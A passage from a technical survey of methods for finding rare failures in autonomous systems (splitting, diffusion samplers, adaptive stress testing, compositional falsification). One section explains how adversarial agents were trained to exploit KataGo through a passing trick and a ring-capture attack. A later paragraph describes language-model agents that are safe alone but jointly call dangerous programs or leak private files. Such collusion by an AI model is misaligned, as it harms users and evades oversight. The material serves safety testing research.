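| 2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 5 | 5.2 |

The method needs no knowledge of the system, but the chosen family limits which failures it can find. If failures lay both above 5 and below −5, the selected runs would average about 0 and the proposal would barely move. A family with two bell curves could handle that case, though the tester would have to know that two are enough.

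### Splitting

Splitting, also called subset simulation, uses no proposal and no weights. It reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities:

P(x > 5) = P(x > 1.28) × P(x > 2.33 | x > 1.28) × … × P(x > 5 | x > 4.75)

The program first runs a batch of ordinary scenarios and keeps the 10% with the lowest scores. In the toy problem, these are the scenarios above about 1.28. It copies them until the batch is full again and makes a small random change to each copy. It rejects any change that moves a scenario back across the threshold and accepts the others with probability min(1, p(new)/p(old)), which keeps the scenarios in their natural proportions. After enough changes, the copies are nearly independent of their originals. The program then keeps the lowest-scoring 10% of the new batch and repeats the process.

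Six such steps, each with a probability of 0.1, bring the threshold to 4.75. The last step has a probability of about 0.29, and the product of all seven probabilities is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the scenarios at each level were fully independent, reaching a 10% error would take about 5,600 runs per level, or about 40,000 in all. Importance sampling needed only 570 runs, but it required knowing where to put the proposal.

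In practice the copies remain related to their originals, and the error depends on how fast the small changes move them apart. Arief and colleagues know of no proof that the complete procedure, including these changes, is efficient. Splitting can also lose a failure region early. If one cause of failure produces near misses and another gives no warning until the last moment, the first threshold removes most of the runs that could have failed from the other cause. When the score stays flat, as it does for the gear requirements in the ARCH-COMP contest, splitting has no basis for choosing which runs to copy.

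### Diffusion models as failure samplers

Since 2024, researchers have tried replacing the bell curve with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. In training, a program adds random noise to an example sequence of disturbances in small steps until only noise is left. The network learns to reverse each step. It can then start from pure noise and produce new sequences that resemble the examples.

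At first, there are hardly any failures to learn from. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting et al., 2024) solves this by gradually lowering a threshold on a robustness score, as in the cross-entropy method. Its network also takes the score as input, so it can learn from ordinary runs what sequences with a score of 10 or 5 look like before it has to generate failures. In each round, the network generates sequences for target scores between the current threshold and failure. The simulator measures their true scores, the threshold drops, and the network trains on all runs so far that score below it.

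Delecki and colleagues tried this on five problems. The largest was a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, where the disturbances were errors in six instrument readings at 200 moments, or 1,200 numbers in total. After 100,000 training runs, 69% of the generated sequences caused a crash. On a lunar landing task with 400 numbers, 67% of sequences caused a failure, while the cross-entropy method with two bell curves found no failures. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary to find the most likely failure, reached 91% on the landing task but kept producing much the same failure.

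*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a car at a four-way intersection. The tested car approaches from the south and a second car from any of the four roads, with random starting positions and speeds. The disturbances are errors in the tested car's readings of the other car's position and velocity at 23 moments. For comparison, the researchers also ran about 770 million plain simulations over three weeks on a computer cluster.

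They compared the generated failures with the true ones on two measures. Density is high when generated failures fall where true failures cluster, and it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of true failures that have at least one generated failure close by. In the last two columns, the diffusion model comes first and the cross-entropy method second:

| Second car comes from | Failures, plain sampling | Failures, diffusion model | Failures, cross-entropy | Density | Coverage |
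|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.34% | 0% | 0.90 / none | 0.80 / none |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 |

The 21.34% is the share of generated runs that crash, not the car's crash rate. It is about 147,000 times the natural frequency, even though it comes from the scenario where failures are rarest. In the other three scenarios, fewer than 2% of the generated runs crash, and in the north the cross-entropy method produces more failures than the diffusion model. The diffusion model has a more consistent advantage in fidelity, since its failures resemble the true ones more closely in every scenario, for example with a density of 0.89 against 0.64 in the east. The true failures also come from a simulator, and Wang and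 colleagues set its sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of them, so none of these rates describes a real car.

In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first trained a single model for all four roads. Failures from the north, which are by far the most common, soon filled the training data, and the model overlooked the others, so each road needed its own model. The researchers could separate the scenarios because they knew in advance that the road mattered. In a system with many interacting parts, a tester may not know how to divide the scenarios, and a single model would miss the rare kinds of failure.

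The same paper compresses each model from 1,000 denoising steps to one, which cuts the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28. That is fast enough for a car to generate possible collisions while it drives. A planner that steered away from them crashed in about 11 of 130,000 simulations, compared with 29 for the original controller. But compression made the samples less varied, and coverage in the north fell from 0.90 to 0.20.

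None of these three papers estimates P from the generated failures. Doing so would require the weights, which depend on the probability that the diffusion model produces each sequence. Delecki and colleagues mention only that such models could supply this probability. Even with the weights, missed failures would remain a problem. In the west, more than half of the true failures had no generated failure nearby. The researchers know this only because they had run 50 million plain simulations of that scenario, and a tester who could run that many would not need the diffusion model.

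### Dense reinforcement learning and what followed

Another line of work changes the behaviour of the surrounding traffic. Shuo Feng and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) trained simulated cars to challenge a driving program, using a method called dense reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and adjusts its parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. Michigan Engineering (2023), the news service of the university where the work began, said the method reduced the testing needed by a factor of about 1,000.

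"Dense" refers to the training data. Each adjustment to the network is based on an average over many moments of driving, nearly all of them uneventful. Liu and Feng had worked out the effect of this a year earlier. Uneventful moments contribute nothing to the average in the long run, but each one adds noise. Replacing their contributions with zero removes that noise and leaves the long-run average unchanged. If one moment in a million is critical, and critical and uneventful moments make contributions of similar size, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. The hard part is deciding which moments are critical. Counting only crashes isn't enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses.

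The approach has since moved from a method towards a testing service. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the traffic to the particular vehicle under test. *TeraSim* (2025) presents an open traffic simulator that makes dangerous encounters more frequent and corrects the crash rate for the increase. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest account of the mathematics.

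At each time step, their program considers every possible manoeuvre of every nearby car and multiplies two numbers: how often human drivers make that manoeuvre in that situation, and how likely it is to end in a crash with the tested car. It picks the car with the highest total and makes that car's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. All other cars drive normally. The weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios at each step:

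w(x) = Π P(u(k) | s(k)) / q(u(k) | s(k))

Here s(k) is the traffic situation at step k, u(k) is what the surrounding cars do, and P and q are the natural and altered probabilities. If a driver would naturally cut in once in 1,000 such situations and the program raises this to once in 10, a run with that cut-in gets a factor of 1/100. Every step where nothing was altered gets a factor of 1. The method avoids the problem with 100 small shifts because it leaves nearly all the probabilities unchanged.

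Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. The program drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of the university's test track, and its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. Many of the crashes were interaction failures. For example, when the program had the right of way in a roundabout, it did not slow for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path. The test also exposed a bug that left the car stuck after it replanned its route around another vehicle. Autoware's developers then fixed the bug.

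The figure's reliability depends largely on the simulated traffic. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, but Liu and colleagues adjusted the drivers' error rates to match real crash data, which partly explains the agreement. The test also gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles, so it leaves out any crash that begins with a perception error.

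The program's second number, the chance that a manoeuvre ends in a crash, comes from a model of a human driver that stands in for the tested car. If the car fails where a human would cope, the search won't make those situations more frequent, and it may take a very long time to encounter them. This hardly matters for Autoware, which crashes so often that plain sampling would measure its crash rate to within 10% in about 33,000 simulated miles, by the rule of 100 failures. A driving program as safe as a human would need 33 million miles. Such a program would also have few ordinary weaknesses left, so a larger share of its crashes might come from situations that the human model rates as harmless.

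## Training an adversary to find the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure by training an agent to choose the disturbances one step at a time. Importance sampling, by contrast, estimates how often failures happen without identifying the most likely one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and applies it to an aircraft collision avoidance system.

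### The decision process and its reward

The method treats a test as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state s is everything in the simulator, including the system under test. At each step the agent picks a disturbance x, the simulator moves to the next state, and the agent receives a reward. The goal is to

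maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), among runs that end in failure.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, not a product, so the reward uses logarithms:

- log p(x | s) for each step
- a bonus R_E, often zero, if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is the distance by which it missed

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the failing run with the highest total is also the most probable. The miss distance guides the agent before any run has failed.

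Suppose that at each of ten steps, the pedestrian at the crossing has a 0.90 probability of staying at the same pace, a 0.09 probability of speeding up slightly, and a 0.01 probability of running. The bonus is zero and d is in metres.

| Pedestrian's behaviour | Outcome | Sum of logs | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up slightly at two steps | Collision at low speed | −5.66 | 0 | −5.66 |
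| Runs during the last three steps | Collision at high speed | −14.55 | 0 | −14.55 |
| Keeps pace throughout | Car passes 6 metres away | −1.05 | −6 | −7.05 |

The low-speed collision wins. Its probability is about 0.0035, while that of the high-speed collision is about 0.0000005.

The weights in this example are poor, however, because the near miss outscores the high-speed collision. If the high-speed collision were the only one possible, the search would return the near miss and report no failure. Multiplying the miss distance by ten fixes this by lowering the near miss's score to −61. A much larger penalty causes another problem, because learning algorithms average over many runs. If every harmless run were penalized by a million, the 9-point gap between the two collisions would have almost no effect on the average.

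*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) splits the penalty for runs without a failure into a constant and an optional term that ranks those runs, so testers can adjust the two separately. The standard reward gives a scrape and a fatal crash the same bonus. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward to account for severity as well as likelihood.

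### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the older TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, the copy of ACAS X on each one issues its own advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The copies exchange messages to avoid sending both aircraft the same way. The simulated pilots followed every advisory exactly, starting five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after later ones. The search controlled their other manoeuvres, using probabilities from US radar data. Failure meant a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically).

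Since ACAS X hides its internal state, the agent chose random seeds instead of setting the disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same flight. To choose them, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the seed sequences tried so far as a branching tree. At each second of a run, the search either draws a new seed or picks the earlier one with the highest value of

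Q + c √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average total reward that followed the seed, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, n is the number of times the search chose this seed, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials. The search caps the number of seeds at each point, at about 25 after 100 visits, because it could otherwise keep drawing new ones and learn little about any of them. Once a run leaves the tree, the search picks the remaining seeds at random, then uses the result to update every Q on the run's path through the tree.

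In 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs each, the search found a near collision in 18. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs each, it found one in 25. Plain random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, and the search then steered towards it, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

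Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot with an advisory to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the advisory too late.

The three-aircraft encounters exposed a clearer interaction failure. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so one aircraft can receive contradictory messages from the other two. That aircraft normally stays level while the others go around it. In some runs, all three received contradictory messages and the same target climb rate, so they kept converging without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

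Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ACAS X handles worse than TCAS. They ran two simulations in parallel with the same seeds, and rewarded the agent when ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained such a failure, from 10 starting positions. When they instead rewarded the agent for making TCAS fail and ACAS X succeed, they found 39 such runs, from 22 starting positions.

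ACAS X issues some advisories later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its advisories so late that, with the pilots' delays, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near collision. In other large simulations, ACAS X had lowered the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. The comparison showed engineers where ACAS X, though safer overall, performed worse than TCAS, so they could decide whether fewer alerts justified the risk in those cases.

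Later work kept the formulation and changed the solver or the system being tested. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses deep reinforcement learning to search for failures of a car with noisy sensors approaching a crosswalk. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships.

### The assumed probabilities

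Some of the near collisions between aircraft resulted largely from simplifications in the pilot model. Simulated pilots continued their planned manoeuvres during the response delay, so some manoeuvred hard against the advisory before responding to it, which real pilots rarely do. The simulator also left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before any advisory. Lee and colleagues therefore think sudden dives towards another aircraft are even rarer than the model's probabilities suggest.

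The formulation also assumes that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, which can change which failure is most likely. At the crossing, the probability that the pedestrian runs for three steps is multiplied by 0.01 for each step. But people who start running usually keep running. If the chance of continuing is 0.9 per step, the probability of the high-speed collision rises to about 0.0039, making it more likely than the low-speed one even though the driving program hasn't changed.

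One remedy is to fit the model to data, as the radar-based model does, although data on the moments before an accident are scarce. Another is to have people review the results, as Lee and colleagues did by hand. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* brings in human knowledge earlier, by guiding the search with states that experts consider critical. Comparing two systems under the same model probably helps too, since some of the model's errors affect both.

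### Opponents trained only to win

There may be no sensible p(x) for an opponent with aims of its own. The tester can then drop the probability term and reward the agent only for beating the system. In driving tests this tends to produce useless results, since an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car at the last moment. The rules of Go prevent this because an opponent can only place a stone or pass, so any opponent could play the winning games that the search finds.

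In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict the replies, without access to the network's weights. An untrained adversary loses nearly every game, so a reward for winning gives it almost nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

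The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without look-ahead search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training the adversary took 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

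They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 2,223 chip-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

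Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting its specific weaknesses. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the second attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a professional to beat practically anyone.

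### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after another 1,155 chip-days of training it won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 network.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, in its later and more heavily trained versions. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New adversaries beat all three:

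| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

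The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary won 81% of games after the nine rounds, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. However, that adversary had used less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, while the ninth adversary had used 26%.

KataGo's training site lists stronger networks up to April 2026, and its update notes don't mention the ring attack. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically, even with a nine-stone handicap, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Beating them with ordinary play is much harder. In July 2026 South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, took 299 moves to beat KataGo in one game, even with a two-stone head start, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported. Ke's remark suggests that the weakness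 persists, but it is weaker evidence than a measured win rate against the 2026 networks would be.

### The same failure again and again

All nine rounds of Tseng and colleagues' alternating defence produced ring attacks. KataGo's developer explains why in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of that work. Rings can vary in size, in the stones inside them and in many other ways, and KataGo misjudges many of the combinations because they rarely occur when it trains against itself. An adversary finds one or two of them more or less by chance. Once it wins, its training does little to push it towards others. Adaptive stress testing can get stuck in the same way. On the lunar landing task, it kept returning much the same crash.

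A stuck adversary can also make a defence look better than it is. Three of the defended networks in the nine rounds held up well against the adversary trained to beat them, but the ninth adversary later beat those networks too.

The obvious remedy is to repair each failure and search again. This worked when banning early passing led to the discovery of the ring attack, but it takes a lot of computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Another option is to change the starting point. Tseng and colleagues started two adversaries from an early version of the original one, before it had learned the ring attack. One discovered the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other learned the ring attack, as the original had.

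Other methods make variety part of the search. Quality-diversity search keeps the worst failure in each of many categories instead of the worst overall. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses it in a tool called MADRID, which doesn't have to train an opponent. However, the tester has to choose the categories, and may miss a failure that differs in some other respect. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) instead prioritizes the tasks that look hardest while keeping the tests evenly spread. This method needs no categories, but evenly spread tests will rarely find a failure as narrow as the gift attack, which depends on one particular shape and order of moves.

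## Testing systems built from many learned components

Most falsification tools treat the system under test as one block, which becomes impractical when the system includes a camera, because a single colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels holds 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values. Testers can instead test only the neural network that interprets the pictures, but many of its mistakes never cause an accident. Compositional falsification combines the two approaches by searching the whole system with a simple stand-in for the network, and searching the network itself only in situations where a mistake could change the outcome.

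### Where a mistake matters

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. If its obstacle detector reacts up to 0.5 seconds late, the car travels up to 10 metres further before braking and may need 35 metres. A detector error can therefore decide whether the car hits an obstacle only if the obstacle first appears between 25 and 35 metres ahead. At shorter distances the car hits it even with a perfect detector, and at longer distances the car stops in time even with the maximum delay.

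If obstacles are equally likely to appear at any distance up to 100 metres, the tester can ignore 90% of them when looking for detector errors. The remaining region shifts with speed, and at 30 m/s it lies between about 56 and 71 metres. It also depends on how badly the detector can perform, so if the detector might never react, the region would have no upper limit unless another sensor took over.

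### The automatic-braking study

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, applied this idea to a simulated car that approaches a stationary one. The car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the distance exactly within 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relies on a camera and AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The requirement is that the gap never reaches zero, and the search has five steps:

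1. Simulate the car with a detector that is always right, and map the speeds and distances at which it avoids a collision.
2. Repeat this with a detector that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in the first map but not in the second. This is the region of uncertainty.
4. Search the real detector for errors on pictures that match this region.
5. Run the full simulation with those errors to see whether the car crashes.

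The first two steps vary only speed and distance, so they need no pictures. For the fourth, a program generated pictures of one car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. The researchers sampled 1,000 evenly spread pictures and interpolated between AlexNet's results on them to build a surrogate for the network. On 300 further pictures, the surrogate's output differed from AlexNet's in 8.7% of cases. AlexNet often missed cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data contained few of them.

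The full simulation then gave these robustness scores:

| Starting speed | Distance | AlexNet's response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Misses the car | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Misses the car | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Detects it, further to the right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Misses the car | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Detects it, further to the left | 12.41 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | Misses the car | 7.40 |
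| 25 mph | 45 m | Misses the car | 7.67 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | Misses the car | 9.93 |

Three of the six misses did no harm. The outcome also changes abruptly, since the car stops with an initial speed of 24 mph and a distance of 35 metres but crashes with 25 mph and 40 metres. A tester therefore can't skip the last step and infer crashes from the detector's errors alone. Another network, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away, which did not matter because the radar covers that distance.

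In total, the search ran each network on about 1,300 pictures and needed few full simulations to confirm the crashes. Dreossi and colleagues don't report how many simulations the two maps took, and they didn't run a search of the whole system for comparison. The study therefore shows that the method finds real failures but doesn't establish how much work it saves.

### VerifAI and Scenic

In the braking study, the researchers linked each picture to a distance by hand. Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, makes such links easier to set up. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and the behaviour of the road users in them, with constraints that every scene must meet (*Scenic*, 2020). A few lines of code can place one car at a random point in a turning lane, another in stopped traffic, and a third 5 to 8 metres behind the second. A simulator then turns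 each sampled scene into consistent sensor data.

VerifAI, a toolkit from Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), searches the scenes that a Scenic program describes, sampling them either at random or by a guided method such as Bayesian optimisation. It stores every failure in an error table, with one column per scene feature, so that engineers can look for what the failures have in common. They can also add the failures to the network's training data.

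In one test, a car had to change lanes around a disabled car and some traffic cones. VerifAI varied the objects' positions, the disabled car's colour, and the tested car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the disabled car behind them was orange. The tested car then changed lanes too late and crashed into the disabled car.

The requirement concerned only the car's path and its distance from the cones, so nobody had to define a correct detection. VerifAI also runs the real network inside the simulation, so it can catch errors that depend on how the car has moved. However, every test requires a full simulation, and the search may run many of them on scenes where the network's output can't affect whether the car meets the requirement.

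### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component delivers, provided that its inputs stay within a given range. For the braking car, the contracts might be:

- **Detector:** in clear weather, the estimated distance is within 1 metre of the true one.
- **Controller:** if the estimate is 26 metres or less, the controller orders full braking.
- **Brakes:** when the controller orders full braking, the car slows at 8 m/s² or more.

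At 20 m/s, these contracts together prevent a collision with an obstacle that comes into view far enough ahead. By the time the obstacle is 25 metres away, the detector's estimate is at most 26 metres, so the car has started to brake. If engineers retrain the detector, they only have to recheck that it meets its contract. The components must also use the same definition for each number they share. If the detector measures distance from the camera and the controller measures it from the front bumper, both can meet their contracts while the car stops too late. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient without such shared definitions.

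Few learned components can meet a contract every time. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, therefore attach probabilities. If one contract holds with a probability of at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

If two components satisfy their contracts 99% and 97% of the time, both contracts hold together at least 96% of the time. This bound subtracts both failure probabilities in full, so it stays valid even if the components tend to fail together. But it weakens as the system grows. For fifty contracts that each hold 99% of the time, the bound is only 50%, and for a hundred it is zero.

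ScenicProver combines mathematical proofs, simulation tests and assumptions supplied by the user. In a braking example, the car takes the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers' assumed guarantees for the radar and laser covered 35% of the scenes, so only the other 65% needed testing. After eight hours, the tool could guarantee a safe distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the system as a whole. For a drone flying along a wall, the guarantee rose from 99.61% to 99.81%, which halves the upper bound on the failure rate.

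These gains depend on the sensor guarantees, which Vin and colleagues assumed and did not test. The simulated errors in the braking example were also easy for a median to filter out. The radar fails by reading too high and the laser by reading too low, so when both fail at once, the median is the camera's reading. A fault that pushed two sensors the same way would corrupt the median.

An assumption can also hold during testing and fail later. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check for this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. From test data, they compute a range for how often each size of perception error occurs. A program then finds the worst outcome possible within those ranges. Finally, they use data from a new environment to compute the probability that the error frequencies there still fall within the ranges.

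They tried this on a simulated vehicle that heads for a waypoint it can locate only roughly. In four unchanged environments, the probability was 65% to 78%. In ten environments with biased estimates, the probability was zero, and the vehicle's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 51%. The check caught every large shift, but the researchers left out smaller shifts that they couldn't classify. They also report the median over all positions, which can hide a change that affects fewer than half of them.

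### Errors that depend on the rest of the system

Compositional falsification works if testers can summarise a component's errors without the rest of the system. They could in the braking study, because the car drove straight ahead and the picture depended on a few known numbers. But when a car steers by its camera, each error changes the next picture. Suppose a lane detector is accurate while the car is within 0.5 metres of the lane's centre, and the controller keeps the car there as long as the detector is accurate. If a gust pushes the car 0.6 metres off centre, neither guarantee applies, and tests of the separate components don't cover what happens next. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) points out that errors can build up from stage to stage, and that a model that omits this effect may underestimate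 the risk to the whole vehicle.

Feedback also makes the region of uncertainty unreliable, because a detector that is always wrong isn't necessarily the worst one. It is the worst for simple braking, where a longer delay never helps. But a car that starts to swerve, stops detecting the obstacle and steers back might hit something it would have missed with a detector that was always right or always wrong. The search would have excluded that scenario as safe.

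Backup components can hide failures from a tester who varies one component at a time. For example, if a controller uses the median of three sensor readings and only one sensor is wrong, the median still lies between the two correct readings. The tester therefore finds an empty region of uncertainty for each sensor and never examines any of them, although two simultaneous errors could cause a crash. Testing every combination of perfect and always-wrong components solves this problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component, from 8 for three components to 1,024 for ten.

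Simultaneous errors would hardly matter if they were independent. Two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 100 would then both miss about one in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, this is about one in 200, or 50 times as often.

Shared training data is one likely source of correlation, and the clearest measurements come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer, but also for more accurate models. Two models with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.87% of such questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.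 These correlations probably overstate how much the models' mistakes overlap. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even independent forecasters would have correlated errors. Neither result shows how often two detectors in a car would miss the same pedestrian.

Sensors can also fail together without shared training. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults, which shift the sensors' readings relative to one another while each sensor still appears to work normally, and software faults, which freeze or delay data before the car combines it. The paper recommends dedicated fault detection because adding more sensors does not solve either problem.

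Wrongly assuming that errors are independent does not always do much damage. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tests a method that makes this assumption and returns a set of possible situations instead of a single best guess. When the researchers introduced correlated errors, the set grew, which kept the probability that the method assigned to it within 4.4 percentage points of the true value. A larger set probably makes the system more cautious, though, because it has to act safely in more situations.

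### Searching for joint failures

One remedy is to search the parts separately and then correct the result with simulations of the whole system. Corso and colleagues describe a method for traffic with several road users that considers each road user alone and estimates the probability that the scene ends in a failure. It then combines the estimates by a simple rule, such as taking their average or maximum. This can miss failures that need two road users to act together, so the method also learns a correction from full simulations. In a complex driving scene, the correction increased the number of failures found.

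Testers can also cover pairs of errors without running every combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces this idea to combinatorial interaction testing, a software engineering technique. If each of ten components is either perfect or always wrong, six well-chosen combinations include every setting of every pair, while full coverage takes 1,024. Those six would include the case of two wrong sensors out of three, but they could miss a failure that needs three particular errors at once.

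*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents CREAD, a tool that coordinates several testing programs that share their results. It is meant to find failures that arise from interactions between perception, planning and control, but so far it disturbs only perception. At a simulated roundabout, CREAD found 52 failures per 100 scenarios. A version without collaboration found 58, but they were slightly less varied.

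Testing AI agents individually does not guarantee that they will be safe when they exchange messages. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two agents that are safe on every input when they run alone, but call a dangerous program when one sends the other a particular number. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that combine their abilities. For instance, if one agent can read a private file and another can send email, they can leak the file together, though neither could alone.

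Contracts could in principle rule out such cases by limiting what the agents may send each other. But the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general method for verifying arbitrary groups of agents, and lists contracts between language-model agents as an open problem because the agents' outputs vary from run to run. Such contracts are also hard to write because a message in plain English has no margin of error comparable to the 1 metre that a contract might allow for a distance estimate.

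## Worst-case outages in power grids

Unlike camera networks and language-model agents, power grids obey a few known equations. A search can use those equations directly and sometimes prove that no other outage of the same size is worse. But the proof applies only to the model of the grid, and the worst outage can change considerably depending on what the model includes.

### One loss and several losses

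Under the N-1 rule, operators run grids so that customers keep their supply if any single line, transformer or generator fails. After a loss, operators adjust the generators so that the grid could survive another. In *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) note that N-1 is still the main operating standard, but they expect data centres and variable renewable generation to make multiple outages a more pressing concern.

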